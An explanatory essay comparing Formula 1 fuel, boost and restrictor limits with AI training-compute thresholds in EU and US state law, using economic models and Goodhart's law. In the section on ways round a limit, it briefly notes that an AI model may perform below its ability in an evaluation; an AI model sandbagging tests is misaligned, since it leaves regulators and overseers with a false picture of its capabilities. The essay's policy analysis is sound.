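# Can limits on measurable inputs hold down capability? Evidence from motor racing and AI compute rules

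## Input limits in motor racing and in AI law

From 2014 to 2025, the rules of Formula 1, the leading international championship for single-seat racing cars, barred engines from burning more than 100 kilograms of fuel an hour. The rule-makers wanted to encourage efficiency and limit power. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a similar threshold for the computation used to train AI models. If a company uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The company must then test the model for safety, report incidents to the authorities and meet several other requirements.

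Both rules regulate an input, fuel or computation, because the rule-makers care about the performance it produces. Competitors cannot do without these inputs, and officials can measure them. But performance also depends on how efficiently the input is used. Engineers who may not burn more fuel can still get more work out of each kilogram, and AI researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each operation. The question in both fields is how much a rule that fixes the amount of an input holds down performance, and for how long.

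Motor racing has limited inputs many times, against clever and well-funded teams, and the results are public in the timing data. AI law is only a few years old. The comparison is imperfect because the fuel rule and the AI rule work differently. Formula 1's fuel rule was an input limit, or cap, which forbids using more than a set amount of something that produces performance, so a car that exceeded it was illegal. The AI Act's figure of 10^25 operations is a threshold, above which a model is still legal but extra duties apply.

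### Why rule-makers measure inputs

A racing authority that wants slower cars can require a restrictor, a fixed narrow opening through which all of an engine's intake air must pass. An official can check its diameter with a gauge before the race, which leaves little to dispute afterwards, and nobody has to predict how fast the car will go. A rule about speed is possible in principle, but compliance would be harder to check because lap times also depend on the driver, the tyres, the weather and how hard the team was trying that day.

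The case for regulating computation in AI is much the same. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then somebody may have misused or stolen it. They can, however, estimate the computation before training starts.

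Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add some practical advantages of measuring training compute. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. It also rises with cost, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms. California has written similar preferences for ease of administration into law. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend each year whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, and must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify.

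The regulated quantity is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for what the rule-maker cares about. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause. Some models that took enormous computation are harmless, and some small specialised ones may not be. In racing, too, the regulated quantity is only loosely linked to danger. Fuel flow constrains power, power affects speed, and speed affects danger, but a car with less power can still lap faster if it corners better.

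Researchers disagree about how closely training compute is tied to AI capability. Heim and Koessler count resistance to evasion among the strengths of training compute, because a developer who uses less of it to stay under a limit generally gets a weaker model, which tends to defeat the purpose. They acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, but they class this as gradual progress rather than active circumvention. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that developers now add so much capability after training that training compute no longer determines what the leading models can do.

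The distinction between progress and circumvention matters more for assigning blame than for judging whether a limit works. If a rule slows a car and ten years of legitimate engineering restore its speed, the car is as fast as it would have been if its engineers had circumvented the rule.

### How a Formula 1 rule is made

The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA) writes and enforces the rules of Formula 1 and other racing series. Formula 1 has separate regulations for how races are run, how cars are designed and how much money teams may spend. The technical regulations set the rules for dimensions, weights, materials and fuel.

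The FIA's engineers usually draft a new technical rule in consultation with engineers from the teams. The draft then goes to a commission on which the FIA, the championship's commercial operator, and the teams all have votes. A change for the current season needs a larger majority than one planned well ahead, though the FIA can act on its own for safety. The FIA's World Motor Sport Council gives final approval. The teams therefore help write the rules that will constrain them, and they see the drafts early. This makes the rules workable, but it also gives the teams' engineers a long time to think about what the wording leaves out.

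Once a rule is in force, a team may ask the FIA whether a design complies. The FIA can also issue a technical directive, a note to teams on how it will interpret or check a rule, without rewriting the rule. It must officially approve, or homologate, the designs of engines and some other parts, and manufacturers may then change them only within narrow bounds. At the race, FIA inspectors measure the cars and report anything irregular to a panel of stewards. The stewards make the initial ruling and can disqualify a car, though teams can appeal.

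The FIA's sporting code rules out the defence that a breach brought no advantage, so a car that uses too much fuel is illegal whether it finishes first or last. Stewards can be this strict because the rule limits an input. If they had to show that an illegal part made the car faster, each case would require an argument about aerodynamics.

### Operations, training and inference

AI laws measure computation by the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for quantities with a decimal point. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, the unit of processor speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from a George Washington University law journal, likens the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's FLOP per second corresponds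 to the car's speed.

Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26. A real training run would take longer because chips fall well short of their rated speed. For comparison, Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4, from 2023, at 2 × 10^25.

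Those operations are used to train a model, which is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Most of this computation has traditionally gone into pre-training, one long run on a broad range of text and other data. Developers then refine the model, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Training compute is the total computation used to produce the model.

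Inference is the computation a trained model does to respond to a prompt. A single response takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. But a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, total inference compute can eventually exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. A developer can also get better results from the same model by using more inference compute on each question, which lets the model reason at length or try several answers.

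There is no agreed standard for what to include in training compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning took so little computation, usually about 1% as much as pre-training and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, so the choice of what to count matters more now. Legislators in Europe, California and New York all included the stages that refine a model after pre-training, but not the computation used to answer users' questions.

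### Compute thresholds in law, December 2026

The European rule has three primary texts. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out the compute threshold, its *Article 52* covers procedure, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers the duties that follow. The primary texts for the American states are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Heim and Koessler describe the federal order, which is no longer in force.

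| Instrument | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force; duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Presumption of systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware |
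| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | A public transparency report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Largely as in California, with the same revenue line, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state |
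| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Notice to the federal government of planned or current training; reports on the security of the model's parameters; results of safety tests |

By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 would be at twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American ones.

The European threshold is flexible in both directions. A developer whose model is over it may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model under the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. The 10^25 figure therefore shifts the burden of proof. It remained in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments to the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows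 that the rules for general-purpose models applied for a year before their developers could be fined. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

California and New York use compute to decide which AI developers their laws cover, and revenue to decide which of those developers have further duties. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must produce transparency and incident reports, but it needs a safety framework only once its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. New York's original act also used compute to define large developers, but the 2026 amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*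 explains.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, and developers can already register. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier-AI law, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says that law also starts in 2027. How long the state laws will last is uncertain, because a federal executive order of December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

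### Duties above a line, or a ban above it

None of these rules caps training compute. A company with enough chips and money may train a model with 10^27 or 10^28 operations in the EU, California or New York, as long as it meets the duties. Heim and Koessler think regulators should use compute thresholds this way, as an initial filter to identify models for closer evaluation. That evaluation should then determine what precautions a model needs.

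Some provisions come nearer to a prohibition. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, but it can easily meet that condition by filing one. Belfield proposes going further, so that regulators might eventually have to approve each of the largest training runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches, and could refuse. Even then, the compute threshold would only determine which training runs need approval. A true cap would forbid anyone to train above a set amount of compute, whatever the safety case. Some people have proposed such caps, but none of the laws in the table contains one. US export controls on AI chips are closer to racing's kind of rule, because they restrict the sale of hardware above set technical limits.

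A racing team cannot pay to exceed the fuel limit, so its engineers work on everything the limit does not restrict. An AI developer can cross a compute threshold and comply with the rules that apply above it, which is cheaper than engineering around the limit. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what the training run costs. Some developers may still prefer to stay below the threshold to avoid publicity or delay, but they have much less reason than a racing team to redesign their work around it.

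For this reason the racing record bears most directly on the proposed hard caps. It is weaker evidence about thresholds, where the main worry is whether the threshold still covers the right models. It can fail to do so even if nobody evades it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months, because the figure dated from 2023 and the industry had advanced since then. Under a cap, those developers could not have raised their training compute past the limit, and would have had to look for the same gains in better algorithms, better data or more computation at the point of use.

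## When a limit on one input limits the result

In the simplest model, output equals efficiency times input. If the rules allow 100 kilograms of fuel an hour, an engine that turns 10% more of the fuel's energy into work makes 10% more power from the same allowance. If engineers achieved that gain every year, power would double in a little over seven years. To keep power constant, the rule-maker would have to cut the allowance by about 9% a year for as long as the gains continued.

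A limit on engine power does not cover the other things that make a car fast. A team that cannot add power can spend its money on grip, and an AI developer with a fixed amount of training compute can collect better data or hire more researchers. How well a limit works depends on how far these other inputs can make up for the limited one.

### The ceiling on output

Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

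Y = (a(E·C)^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the result, C is the limited input, and E is how efficiently the producer uses it, so E·C is the effective amount of that input. L is all other inputs combined, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the limited input matters. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily L can replace E·C. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

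When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding more of one soon stops helping unless the other also increases. A baker with unlimited flour but only twelve eggs can make a limited number of cakes. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, like butter and margarine. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes Y = (E·C)^a × L^(1−a).

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. This leaves only the term for the limited input, so Y cannot exceed a^(1/ρ)·E·C, however large L becomes. There is no such ceiling when σ is 1 or more, and increasing L can raise Y without limit.

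Suppose a is 0.5 and a rule fixes C at 1. The table gives the output for different amounts of L, before and after efficiency doubles.

| | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 100 | L unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, E = 1 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| σ = 0.5, E = 2 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 3.92 | 4 |
| σ = 1, E = 1 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 10.0 | no ceiling |
| σ = 1, E = 2 | 1.41 | 4.47 | 14.1 | no ceiling |
| σ = 2, E = 1 | 1.00 | 4.33 | 30.3 | no ceiling |
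| σ = 2, E = 2 | 1.46 | 5.24 | 32.6 | no ceiling |

When σ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in everything else does not quite double output, but doubling efficiency doubles the ceiling on output. When σ is 2, neither the limit nor efficiency matters much once L is large. At L = 100, doubling E increases output by only about 8%.

The ceiling also depends on the weight a. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for AI research with a fixed number of human researchers and unlimited AI labour. With a σ of 0.61, AI that could do half the research tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, and AI that could do 90% of them would raise it at most about 370-fold. A producer can therefore raise the ceiling by reorganising the work so that less of it needs the scarce input.

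That kind of reorganisation takes time, so σ is likely to be higher in the long run. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites this hypothesis from the economist Charles Jones. Firms that suddenly gain workers but no machines cannot use the extra workers well at first, but over the years they invent methods that suit the new mix. If the same is true in racing, a limit will be most effective in its first season.

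The value of σ also depends on which result is measured. Almost nothing can replace fuel in producing engine power, but grip can replace power in producing a fast lap. A fuel limit can therefore restrict power much more than speed.

### Estimates for AI research

The published estimates for AI concern the research that produces better algorithms. In this version of the model, Y is research effort, C is the compute available for experiments, and L is the work of researchers, human or artificial. The debate is about whether AI systems doing the research could speed up progress enormously without more chips, but it bears equally on what a limit on chips would do. For simplicity, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the extreme assumption that experimental compute is the only input that matters.

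Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 annual observations of four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of headcount, wages, compute and chip rental prices. If each firm chooses the cheapest mix of staff and research compute, as their method assumes, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

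The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. Changing one assumption reduced the estimate to −0.10. The theory does not permit a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The second version assumes that researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the largest current models. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the firms shifted their spending towards it, as one would expect if computation could replace staff. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, the firms were spending a growing share of their money on an input that was becoming more expensive relative to wages, as buyers do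 when they cannot do without it.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would bias σ if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed constant. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the near-frontier regression, which probably explains much of its almost perfect fit.

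The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It drops to 1.49 if Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 if they calculate compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, though 0.89 is below the important threshold of 1 and the other two estimates are above it. Neither 1.49 nor 0.89 is clearly distinguishable from 1.

No firmer measurement has appeared since. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give research teams randomised amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Tadepalli borrows the value of 0.61 from an economic model of AI automation and allows a range from 0 to 0.83.

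Others judge values of σ by the ceiling they imply. One estimate of σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research were similar and a were 0.5, unlimited researchers with today's chips could speed up software progress at most about fivefold. Forethought considers a limit below tenfold implausible, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. It adds that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past decade without any apparent slowdown in algorithmic progress. Forethought puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, which implies a ceiling of 32 times or more.

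There is evidence for tighter limits. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports a University of Chicago team's finding that the largest past advances in algorithms needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers guessed, with much uncertainty, that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster. If those guesses are the largest speed-ups possible and a is 0.5, σ is between 0.5 and about 0.8.

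Compute would still be important even if σ were exactly 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the weight on compute at about two thirds, based on how AI companies split their research spending. With that weight, ten times as many researchers using the same chips would only roughly double research effort.

A σ somewhat below 1 therefore seems more likely than one far above it. The only high estimate comes from the version that ignores the growing size of experiments, and it does not hold under a different method of pricing compute. But the evidence is weak, and much of it consists of guesses or figures borrowed from other industries.

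Even if σ is low, a compute limit would not stop AI capability from improving. It would cap the pace of research, but algorithms would keep improving. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* adds that a constant-elasticity function describes a single period, so by itself it omits how accumulated ideas make the same chips more productive later. For example, more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.

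A cap on the size of a single training run would leave developers free to buy more chips for research. Because the cap would also stop the largest models from growing, each new batch of chips would allow more experiments at close to full size. A cap on a developer's total computation would slow research much more.

### Four ways round a limit

A rule limits an input, C, only as officials measure it. A competitor's actual use is the official reading, plus any extra it uses when nobody is measuring, plus any it uses outside the accounts. In the production function, a competitor can therefore raise output, Y, in four ways while the reading stays at the limit.

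A competitor can raise E by getting more from each unit of the limited input. This is ordinary engineering, and a rule-maker may even want it, as Formula 1 did with its fuel limit.

It can also add to L, the inputs that the rule does not count. For a rule on training compute, one of these is inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The trained network was already strong, but it played far better when it could also search through possible moves during a game. A limit on its training would not have covered the strength it gained from this search.

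Another way around a limit is to use more of the input in practice than in the test. A racing part may stay rigid when an inspector loads it with weights but bend at speed. The same trick works when officials measure performance directly, because a driver can hold back while being measured and an AI model may perform below its ability in an evaluation.

Finally, a competitor can move work to where the limit doesn't count it. A racing team might have a sister company do its research. An AI developer can train a model on the outputs of another company's stronger model, a method called distillation. The other company has already done much of the computation behind the result, and the developer may not have to count any of it in its own total.

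The elasticity of substitution (σ) affects how competitors respond to a limit. In the table's example with σ at 0.5 and L at 10, another 1% of effective input raises output by about 0.9%, and another 1% of L raises it by about 0.1%. With σ at 2 and L at 100, those figures are reversed. When other inputs are good substitutes for the limited one, competitors will put their effort into those. When the limited input is hard to replace, they have more reason to improve efficiency and to conceal how much they use.

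### Why proxies fail

Fuel flow and training compute are proxies, and Goodhart's law is a general theory of how proxies fail. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the more popular version, that a measure of success stops being a good measure once it becomes the target.

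Goodhart's own wording suits input limits better. A racing team wants speed, not a high fuel-flow reading, so it keeps the reading at the limit and makes the car as fast as it can by other means. The old relationship between fuel and speed then no longer holds.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* illustrates the regressional version with a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with skill, so the team will pick some poor players. A compute threshold likewise misclassifies some models, even if no developer reacts to it. In the extremal version, the relationship between the measure and the goal holds over the usual range but changes outside it. For instance, data from unrestricted engines may be a poor guide to an engine designed for a restrictor from the start.

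In the causal version, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that changing one may therefore not change the other. Developers with the most compute also tend to have the best researchers and data. To the extent that the researchers and data explain the strength of their models, a limit on compute will achieve less than the historical correlation suggests. In the adversarial version, people deliberately game the proxy. For example, the colonial government of Hanoi once paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

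A proxy that fails may be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the gap between the proxy and the goal. If very large gaps are common enough, pushing hard on the proxy can make results worse by the standard of the goal. Their proof concerns maximising a proxy, so it does not apply directly to limits, but limits can also do harm. For example, if a cap on power led teams to seek all their speed gains in the corners, crashes there might become more dangerous.

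*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), applies similar ideas to law. A rule is misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. It may be overinclusive, covering things it should not, or underinclusive, missing things it should cover. Some misspecification is worth accepting. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

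LawAI gives the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as an example of an underinclusive rule. The treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which the treaty did not forbid. The United States extended its early-warning systems to detect them, and in 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that named such missiles.

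The other example did not depend on such a plan. In 1992 the US Congress required royalties on digital recording equipment. It expected every home to have a digital tape recorder and wrote the law around those machines. The law's definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer hard drive. When MP3 players appeared, a court ruled that an early model, the Rio, fell outside the law because it copied its music from a hard drive. The court acknowledged that this would remove most of the act's effect. LawAI's remedies include using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often and stating a rule's purpose in its text.

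A numerical line can also change behaviour close to it. Economists use the word notch for a point where a small change in a measured quantity brings a large change in tax or treatment. The US gas guzzler tax has one at 22.5 miles per gallon, where a car's tax falls from $1,000 to nothing. In *Car Notches* (2012), James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found that fuel-economy ratings bunched on the favourable side of such lines because carmakers adjusted them to just qualify for better treatment.

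The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also a notch. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 could avoid the presumption of systemic risk by cutting its compute by 9%, while one that planned to use 5 × 10^25 would have to cut it by 80%. Any bunching should therefore come from developers whose plans were only slightly above the threshold.

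## Limits on air and fuel in racing engines

An engine makes power by burning fuel in air, and a short product gives its output:

P = E × q × d × V × n/2

V is the displacement, the total volume that the pistons sweep. The crankshaft turns n times a second, and the 2 is there because a four-stroke engine takes in air only on every second turn. Air enters the cylinders at density d, and the fuel gives off heat q per kilogram of air. E is efficiency, here the share of that heat that reaches the crankshaft as work.

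Racing authorities have limited nearly every term at various times. If they limit V alone, engineers can still raise d, n and E. If they limit the flow of air or fuel, which covers several terms at once, engineers have little left to improve except efficiency.

### Displacement

Displacement is easy to check, since an official needs only the bore, the stroke and the number of cylinders, but it limits power only indirectly. From 1966, Formula 1 let teams choose between a 3-litre engine that drew in air at atmospheric pressure (an "unblown" engine) and a 1.5-litre engine with a compressor to force air in. Nobody raced the smaller kind until July 1977, when Renault used one with a turbocharger, in which exhaust gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor.

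The advantage took years to appear. According to Renault (2013), the first car blew up so often that it was nicknamed the "Yellow Teapot", and the company did not win a race until 1979. Motor Sport's *Formula One Trend of Design* noted that in early 1981 Renault was still the only firm to have raced such an engine, though several rivals were preparing theirs. By 1986 every car in the field had one.

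*2nd Pressure-Charged Era (2PC) 1983*, a technical history of the turbo engines, compares the engines that powered the champion drivers of 1982 and 1983. The 1982 engine was a naturally aspirated 3-litre Cosworth with 515 horsepower, and the 1983 engine was a 1.5-litre BMW turbo with 740. The BMW had half the displacement and turned 7% more slowly, but its intake air was about three times as dense. Multiplying those three ratios (0.5 × 0.93 × 3.04) gives 1.41, close to the actual power ratio of 1.44. The BMW therefore owed almost all of its advantage to denser intake air, which the displacement rule did not limit.

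Engineers could not raise density indefinitely, because a hot, compressed mixture tends to explode before the flame reaches it. This explosion, called knock, destroys pistons. A fuel's octane rating measures its resistance to knock, and the rules limited petrol to 102 octane. But laboratories measured octane in a slow-running engine with one large cylinder. *Knock-resistance in Pressure-Charged engines*, from the same technical history, explains how BMW's fuel supplier took advantage of this in mid-1983. It mixed toluene, which resists knock extremely well, with just enough heptane, which does not resist it at all, to bring the test result down to 102. In a small racing cylinder at over 10,000 revolutions a minute, the same mixture withstood far more pressure than ordinary petrol. The chemistry was not new, since the British engineer Harry Ricardo had tested toluene in 1919.

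BMW's rivals had to follow. By 1986, under the same displacement limit, Honda was running about twice the intake pressure of the 1981 Renault and getting about twice the power. That was 1,200 horsepower in qualifying, when an engine had to survive only a few laps. Estimates for the BMW reached 1,300.

Lap times fell as well. In 1977 at Silverstone, where Renault made its debut, James Hunt took pole position in a 3-litre McLaren with a lap of 1 minute 18.5 seconds. In 1985, Keke Rosberg lapped the same layout in 1 minute 5.6 seconds in a turbocharged Williams-Honda. Tyres and bodywork had also changed, so the engine accounts for only part of those 13 seconds.

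MotoGP, the top class of motorcycle racing, cut its maximum engine displacement by 19% in 2007, from 990 to 800 cubic centimetres, largely to slow the bikes down. Manufacturers responded with engines that revved higher, so power fell by less than displacement did, from roughly 240 horsepower to somewhat over 210. The smaller engines also made the bikes more agile, and riders could brake later and carry more speed through the corners. At the first race of 2007, in Qatar, Casey Stoner beat the 990s' lap record by more than half a second. The 800s were slower on the straights at first, but in 2009 Dani Pedrosa's reached 349 kilometres an hour at Mugello, then the highest speed recorded in MotoGP. The class returned to larger engines in 2012 and added a limit on cylinder bore, which makes very high revs harder to reach.

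### Boost pressure and fuel quantity

Formula 1's next limit was on boost, the pressure at which the turbocharger delivers air. The FIA's *Formula One Technical Regulations* (1987) required every turbo engine to have an approved relief valve set to 4 bar, about four times atmospheric pressure.

Pressure is only a proxy for density. At a given pressure, cooler air is denser and carries more oxygen, so a team could have stayed within 4 bar and still gained power by chilling the intake air. To prevent this, the drafters banned every form of intake cooling except a simple heat exchanger between the compressed air and the outside air. They also banned water injection, chilled fuel, and any scoop that could direct air at the relief valve.

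The 4-bar limit changed nothing for some teams. McLaren's Porsche engines were already running at 3.2 bar in races and 3.8 bar in qualifying. The 1988 rules lowered the limit to 2.5 bar and cut the fuel allowance for a race from 195 litres to 150. Turbos were to be illegal from 1989, so an engine developed for these limits could be used for only one season. Honda developed one anyway, and its engineers later published the results.

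*Honda Formula One Turbo-charged V-6 1.5L Engine* (Otobe, Goto and colleagues, 1989) reports a maximum of 685 metric horsepower (504 kilowatts) at 2.5 bar. The previous year's engine had made 1,010. Hebb, in *Formula for Success*, calculates that the cut in pressure alone should have left about 630, so Honda recovered about 55 horsepower. Running the engine 500 revolutions a minute faster should account for about half of that. Much of the rest probably came from a higher compression ratio, which is the cylinder volume with the piston at the bottom divided by the volume with it at the top. A higher ratio extracts more work from the same fuel but makes knock more likely. With less boost and a fuel of 84% toluene, Honda could raise the ratio from a little over 7 to 9.4.

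The limit therefore held down power quite well, since the engine was still 32% less powerful than its predecessor after all of Honda's work. It had much less effect on lap times. Ayrton Senna took pole position at Imola with Honda engines in 1987, 1988 and 1989. His 1988 lap, with a third less power, was 1.3 seconds, or about 1.5%, slower than his 1987 lap. In 1989, with a new engine that had no turbo, he was within two tenths of a second of his 1987 time. He had moved from Lotus to McLaren after 1987, so the comparison also includes the difference between their cars.

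The 1988 limits also did not let the naturally aspirated cars catch up, although those cars had larger engines, a lower minimum weight and unlimited fuel. Honda's *RA168E* records that McLaren won 15 of the 16 races with the turbocharged engine. A turbocharged Ferrari won the other race.

The limit on fuel quantity had a longer history, starting in 1984 at 220 litres, along with a ban on refuelling during races. Because the limit was set by volume, teams chilled their petrol to around −30°C, which shrank it enough to fit another ten litres or so into the tank. The authorities banned chilling for 1985. Toluene offered a similar gain, because a litre of it holds nearly 10% more energy than a litre of ordinary petrol.

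A limit on total fuel constrains average power over a race, but not peak power. It had no effect in qualifying. In races, drivers could switch to a high-power setting to overtake, then make up for the extra fuel by running lean later. Some misjudged their fuel use. At the 1986 German Grand Prix, both McLarens were in second and third when they ran out of fuel on the last lap because of inaccurate gauges.

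But the rule did make engineers care about efficiency. For races in 1988, Honda used less fuel in the mixture, let the intake air run warmer, and heated the fuel to 80°C so that it would vaporise better. *Knock-resistance in Pressure-Charged engines* puts the loss at about 10% of maximum power and the saving at about 12% of the fuel used for each unit of power. The improvement since 1981 was larger. That year's Renault needed 250 litres a race for 550 horsepower, while the 1988 Honda in race tune produced 611 from 150 litres, using 46% less fuel per horsepower. Much of this improvement came from electronic engine management, which could meter the right amount of fuel at every speed and load, whereas the old mechanical systems had supplied extra fuel as a safety margin.

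### Restrictors and choked flow

A restrictor limits the mass of air entering the engine each second, which is d × V × n/2 in the formula. Because this limits the combined effect of displacement, boost and revs, if an engineer raises one, the others must fall.

It works because air cannot pass through the narrowest point of the opening faster than sound. To see how much gets through, take still air outside the engine at pressure p₀ and absolute temperature T₀. As it speeds up towards the opening it cools, because its energy of motion comes out of its heat. If M is its speed as a multiple of the speed of sound, conservation of energy gives

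T₀/T = 1 + (γ − 1)M²/2

where T is the temperature of the moving air and γ is a property of the gas, 1.4 for air. The air also becomes thinner as it cools. Mass flow is density times area times speed, and substituting the relations for an ideal gas without friction gives

ṁ = A p₀ √(γ/(R T₀)) × M × [1 + (γ − 1)M²/2]^(−(γ + 1)/(2(γ − 1)))

Here A is the area of the opening and R is the gas constant for air, 287 joules per kilogram per kelvin. At low speeds, a higher M means more flow. As M approaches 1, the thinning of the air cancels more and more of the gain, and the expression peaks at exactly M = 1. Engineers then call the flow choked. Stronger suction from the engine makes no difference, since a change in pressure travels at the speed of sound and cannot get upstream past air that is moving just as fast. For air, the maximum is

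ṁ = 0.0404 × A p₀/√T₀

in kilograms per second, with the other quantities in metres, pascals and kelvins.

Rally cars have long used air restrictors about 34 millimetres in diameter. An opening that size has an area of 0.000908 square metres and passes at most 0.22 kilograms of air a second on a 15°C day at sea level. If the engine burns one part of fuel to 13 parts of air by weight, and petrol holds 43 megajoules per kilogram, the engine receives about 720 kilowatts of fuel energy. It can deliver about 240 kilowatts (320 horsepower) at 33% efficiency, or 290 kilowatts (390 horsepower) at 40%.

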